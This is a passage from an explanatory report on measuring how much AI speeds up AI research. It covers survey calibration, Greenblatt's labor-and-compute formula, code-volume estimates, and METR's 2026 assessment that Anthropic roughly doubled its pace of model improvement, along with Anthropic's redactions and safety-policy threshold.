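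Estimates need to be compared with measurements of the same quantity, because people can be right about one quantity and wrong about another. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analyzed work records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made developers more productive at coding, but the firms' software output rose by less. With agents, this was because code review took longer and led to more revisions. A developer at one of these firms could report her coding speed accurately and still be wrong if she assumed that the firm's output had grown as much.

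The 2025 trial measured time on tasks that developers had listed in advance, while METR's 2026 survey mainly asked about the value of a month's work, so a reliable correction for answers about speed would not correct answers about value. Nobody has yet found a way to measure value by timing work. The closest substitute might be to have managers compare a month's work done with and without AI, not knowing which was which, though many researchers would probably refuse to take part.

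Estimates of speed would be easier to calibrate. A laboratory could have 40 researchers list their tasks for the next few weeks, decide by coin flip which ones they do with AI, time them all, and then ask each researcher how much time AI had saved on those tasks. With enough variation between people, this would show whether their estimates are off by a constant factor, by a constant number of percentage points or in no consistent way. To limit refusals, METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It has also considered having each person work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would prevent people from withholding only the tasks that suit AI best but might lead even more of them to decline to take part.

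METR's opinion of surveys seems to have softened. Becker and colleagues concluded from the 2025 trial that field experiments were important because developers and experts had both been so wrong, and METR later cited such errors when it criticized Anthropic's survey on replacing researchers. By May 2026, it described surveys as flawed but useful. Surveys are cheap, can cover many kinds of work, and are easy for AI companies to run on their own staff. These positions are compatible, since the 2025 paper warned against relying on surveys alone. But part of the case for surveys is that trials have become so difficult, which doesn't make survey answers more accurate.

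METR has since used surveys alongside other evidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic drew on employee surveys, about 15 interviews, and data on staffing, computing power and the performance of the company's models. A survey used this way can be informative even if it doesn't give the exact size of the gain. If staff report much larger gains while the other measures stay flat, the discrepancy is worth investigating.

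Repeated surveys might also show whether gains are growing even if every answer is too high, but only if people keep overestimating by the same factor. Suppose respondents work 1.5 times as fast with one model and 1.8 times as fast with the next. If they overestimate their speed by a factor of 1.5 with the first model and, having gained experience, by 1.2 with the second, they will report about 2.3 and then 2.2. Their reported speed would fall slightly although their actual speed rose by a fifth. Timing even a small group of respondents in each round could reveal this discrepancy.

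## From individual gains to faster AI progress

In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, mostly because of AI. In informal polls that October, Anthropic's staff had said AI made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Both figures could be right, because faster researchers still have to share a limited supply of processors, and better research is only one source of AI progress.

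### Does a faster researcher mean faster progress?

Researchers' use of AI speeds up AI progress only if it makes them more productive, their extra output includes work that is a bottleneck to progress, and a shortage of computing power doesn't cancel the gain.

AI almost certainly speeds up at least some research work now. Self-reports are a poor measure of how much, but in METR's experiment with a training script, people using Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as people using the older Claude Opus 4.6.

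It is harder to show that the gain extends to the work that limits progress. Kwa notes that in April 2026 Anthropic reported that most of its acceleration was in engineering and little was in research judgment. Suppose Ines, the hypothetical doctoral student, tests two ideas a month, each with a 20% chance of working. With an agent she can test four, but she was already testing her best two, and the others have only a 5% chance each. Doubling her experiments therefore raises her expected successes by only 25%, from 0.4 to 0.5 a month.

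If the ideas she used to skip were just as good, her results would double. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one Anthropic researcher told METR that staff now test far more ideas, including kinds they once skipped because the coding alone would have taken a day or more. People who skip ideas because they are tedious to test may well skip good ones. But a commenter on Kwa's post said they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often. This may not apply to research, because customers decide which product ideas are good.

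Computing power is the most disputed part of the argument. Suppose Ines spends 20 days of a 30-day project working and the other 10 waiting for training runs. If an agent did her work instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so AI could make it at most three times as fast unless the waiting time also shrank. Ines could shorten the wait by having the agent look for bugs before a long run, try the idea on a smaller model first, and stop a hopeless run early. How much AI speeds up research depends largely on how much labor can make up for scarce processors in this way.

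### Greenblatt's formula

In Redwood Research's essay on Anthropic's fourfold figure, Greenblatt puts labor and computing power into one formula:

research speed = (labor acceleration)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

Research speed means how quickly researchers find better algorithms, including better ways to design and train models. Labor acceleration is serial, meaning that all staff work faster at everything, and computing power means the processors available for experiments. Each is a multiple of its starting level. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both labor acceleration and computing power doubles research speed. Doubling labor acceleration alone multiplies research speed by only 1.46 (2 to the power 0.55).

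With a fourfold labor acceleration and no extra processors, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Overall AI progress speeds up by less. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of that progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which don't grow faster when staff work faster. Progress is then about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). With a twofold labor acceleration, it is about 1.3 times as fast.

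Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor. The choice makes a large difference to the speed of overall progress:

| Labor acceleration | Labor exponent 0.3 | Labor exponent 0.55 | Labor exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's estimate for Anthropic in spring 2026) | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |
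| 12 (Anthropic's informal polls in October 2026) | 1.74 | 2.95 | 4.13 |

To double progress, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast with an exponent of 0.55, 3.7 times with 0.7, and 21 times with 0.3. Greenblatt says the requirement would be around 8 times under a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic said its fourfold gain would have to grow about tenfold, which implies a requirement of 40 times, well above all of these. Under Greenblatt's main version of the formula, if staff worked 40 times as fast, progress would be more than five times as fast.

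The formula describes the speed of research at one moment, so it leaves out diminishing returns, which slow progress as researchers use up the easier improvements. Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about thirtyfold, because beyond that labor might become a much poorer substitute for processors.

### Why survey answers don't fit the formula

A value gain is different from a labor acceleration, and treating it as one can understate or overstate how much AI speeds up progress. The highest of METR's survey medians is a value gain of 2, which would imply that AI makes progress 1.3 times as fast if it were treated as a labor acceleration.

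The estimate is too low if respondents took processor time into account. Suppose Ines says that without AI she would have needed two months to produce work as valuable as last month's. Those two months would also have given her twice as much processor time. In the formula, doubling both labor and computing power doubles research speed, so her answer already means her research goes twice as fast. She had to work at about 3.5 times her normal speed to achieve that with one month of processor time. If the same were true of everyone who works on AI, progress would be about 1.7 times as fast.

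The estimated gain in progress is too high if respondents were thinking of extra staff. To match its current output without AI, a group might need either 2.25 times as many people or the same people working 1.5 times as fast. Entering 2.25 in the formula instead of 1.5 raises the estimate from 17% to 37%.

One person's gain can also slow down their colleagues. If Ines uses her spare time to run more experiments, everyone else in her department waits longer for the processors. She could correctly report a large gain while the department gained much less. Surveys in which people report only on their own work don't measure these delays.

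### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 for Anthropic's researchers is easier to use because it is meant as a labor acceleration and is based on the amount of merged code instead of a survey. Under Greenblatt's formula, it implies progress about 1.4 times as fast. Kwa's simplest calculation, before adjusting for less valuable code, gives a labor acceleration of 2.83 and research 1.77 times as fast.

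Kwa expects research speed to double at a labor acceleration of about 3.5. Greenblatt uses the same exponents but gives a higher figure, 5.3, because it is for a doubling of all AI progress, including the third that comes from larger training runs.

The rise in code also bears on whether coding was holding researchers back. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, they could do twice as much of the other work and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that either extra code can replace some of the other work, for example by letting researchers test an idea they would once have debated, or much of the new code has little value.

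Kwa also calculates that if extra code is a poor substitute for other work, coding must have become about 23 times as fast, and researchers would now spend only 17% of their time on it. If it is a very good substitute, coding would be only about four times as fast, and they would spend 95% of their time on it. Anthropic could learn which is closer to the truth by recording how its researchers spend a typical week.

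These calculations assume that researchers divide their time sensibly and that a line of code is worth as much as before. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. One reason is that AI may write longer code for the same job. Kwa replies that AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times its old level, so a switch from human code to wordier AI code can't explain much of the rise to 5.8 and then 8 times over the next two quarters. But Kwa admits that code could become more bloated once researchers no longer have time to read it.

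### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An evaluator can measure how fast a company's models improve and then ask why, instead of adding up individual gains. METR did this from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied internal data and let METR interview its staff.

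Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the increase were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, so this estimate may not apply to open-ended work such as choosing a research question.

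The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

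The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier scores or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

#### A jump or a faster trend

A single large improvement can look like faster progress. Suppose a score normally rises by 15 points a year, and one unusually good model adds another 10. The score rises by 25 points that year, about 1.7 times the usual amount, but it may rise by only 15 the next year.

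Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. METR considered a lasting change more plausible because of newer unreleased models. There may also have been both a jump and a lasting change. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fitted it quite well.

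Anthropic's pace of progress before late 2025 matters as much as its pace since then. If its earlier progress was unusually slow, a return to its normal pace would look like an acceleration.

#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On that estimate, if Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. Bot Mutiny reports that METR called its guess substantially uncertain. METR did confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

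Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. New training methods can also speed up progress without making researchers any faster. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability. The acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 but had become less important by the following October.

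The staff polls played only a small part in METR's conclusion because METR treated them as very loose evidence. People voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and their estimates of labor acceleration averaged about 12. In Greenblatt's formula, a true labor acceleration of 12 would make progress about three times as fast, at the top of the range METR considered unsurprising. The polls may have overstated the gain, perhaps because people were thinking of the tasks that AI speeds up most. Alternatively, scarce processors may hold research back more than Greenblatt's main exponents imply. An exponent of 0.3 would lower the overall speedup to 1.7.

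Researchers also told METR about "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon contribute on its own to the most important parts of training a model. AI could not yet do so in a highly significant way, so the acceleration has so far come mainly from AI helping people.

#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes details of bottlenecks and forecasts, as well as estimates of algorithmic progress, which would test Greenblatt's formula most directly. Readers can examine the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR on how much of the acceleration is due to AI and whether anything will soon slow it.

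Anthropic said it didn't want confidential information to help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

METR took no payment and controlled its own conclusions, but its review had limits. It studied records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. One METR team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also notes that it could lose future access if it criticizes a company's redactions.

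### Working backwards from a doubling

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, researchers' individual gains must be much larger. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) tries to estimate how much larger. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Cotra first estimates how much faster algorithms are improving. Since training compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the doubling and AI's share of it. Cotra then assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, so each has an exponent of 0.5. The labor gain is therefore the square of the gain in algorithms, or between 4 and 9.

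Cotra then accounts for diminishing returns. Before AI helped much, companies kept up a steady pace by hiring more people and buying more processors as good ideas became harder to find. When progress doubles, researchers use up the easy ideas twice as fast, but companies still hire at about the old rate, so AI has to help more each month to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the gain might have to be about 10 after several months of faster progress.

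Cotra notes that this is close to the 12 from Anthropic's polls, but the match is weak support because the polls were rough and the calculation could have given very different numbers. Greenblatt's formula gives a labor acceleration of 4.2 when combined with METR's guess that AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. Varying the exponent from 0.7 to 0.3 gives results from 3 to 14, even before accounting for diminishing returns.

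#### What a doubling says about computing power

Some economists have argued that faster labor achieves little unless computing power also grows faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest versions of this view, because labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without hitting that limit. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

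Davidson still thinks computing power could become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers might not discover them until they can do bigger training runs. Both possibilities are compatible with what has happened so far. A laboratory might have enough processors for staff who work four times as fast but run short if they work twenty times as fast.

The argument also depends on AI having caused the doubling. If hiring or a new training method explains most of it, the acceleration is little evidence of whether faster labor alone is enough. Davidson accepts this and adds that a skeptic would then have to conclude that a given amount of effort now produces more AI progress. That would also make AI progress more likely to accelerate once AI does all the research.

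#### Who expected this

Few outside experts seem to have predicted an acceleration this large. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial one and that Greenblatt had expected only a 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold speedup in 2026. Putting Greenblatt's spring estimate of labor acceleration, 1.55, into the formula gives 1.18, which is within that range. METR's figure of about 1.8 for AI alone is much higher. AI may have improved more between spring and October than Greenblatt expected, or the spring estimate may have been too low from the start.

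Kwa wrote in mid-2026 that research speed could double within the next year or so. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) said that AI agents might match human researchers on difficult, months-long projects in under a decade if trends held.

### Anthropic's own estimate and its threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains, the July 2026 version requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and that the increase plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

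In April, Anthropic had described itself as well short of such a doubling. Its public risk report in August said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

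The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure with evidence this uncertain, but it determines which side of the threshold the company is on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment, METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the threshold. METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

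In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on METR's assessment and the policy, Cotra thought the company had already crossed it.
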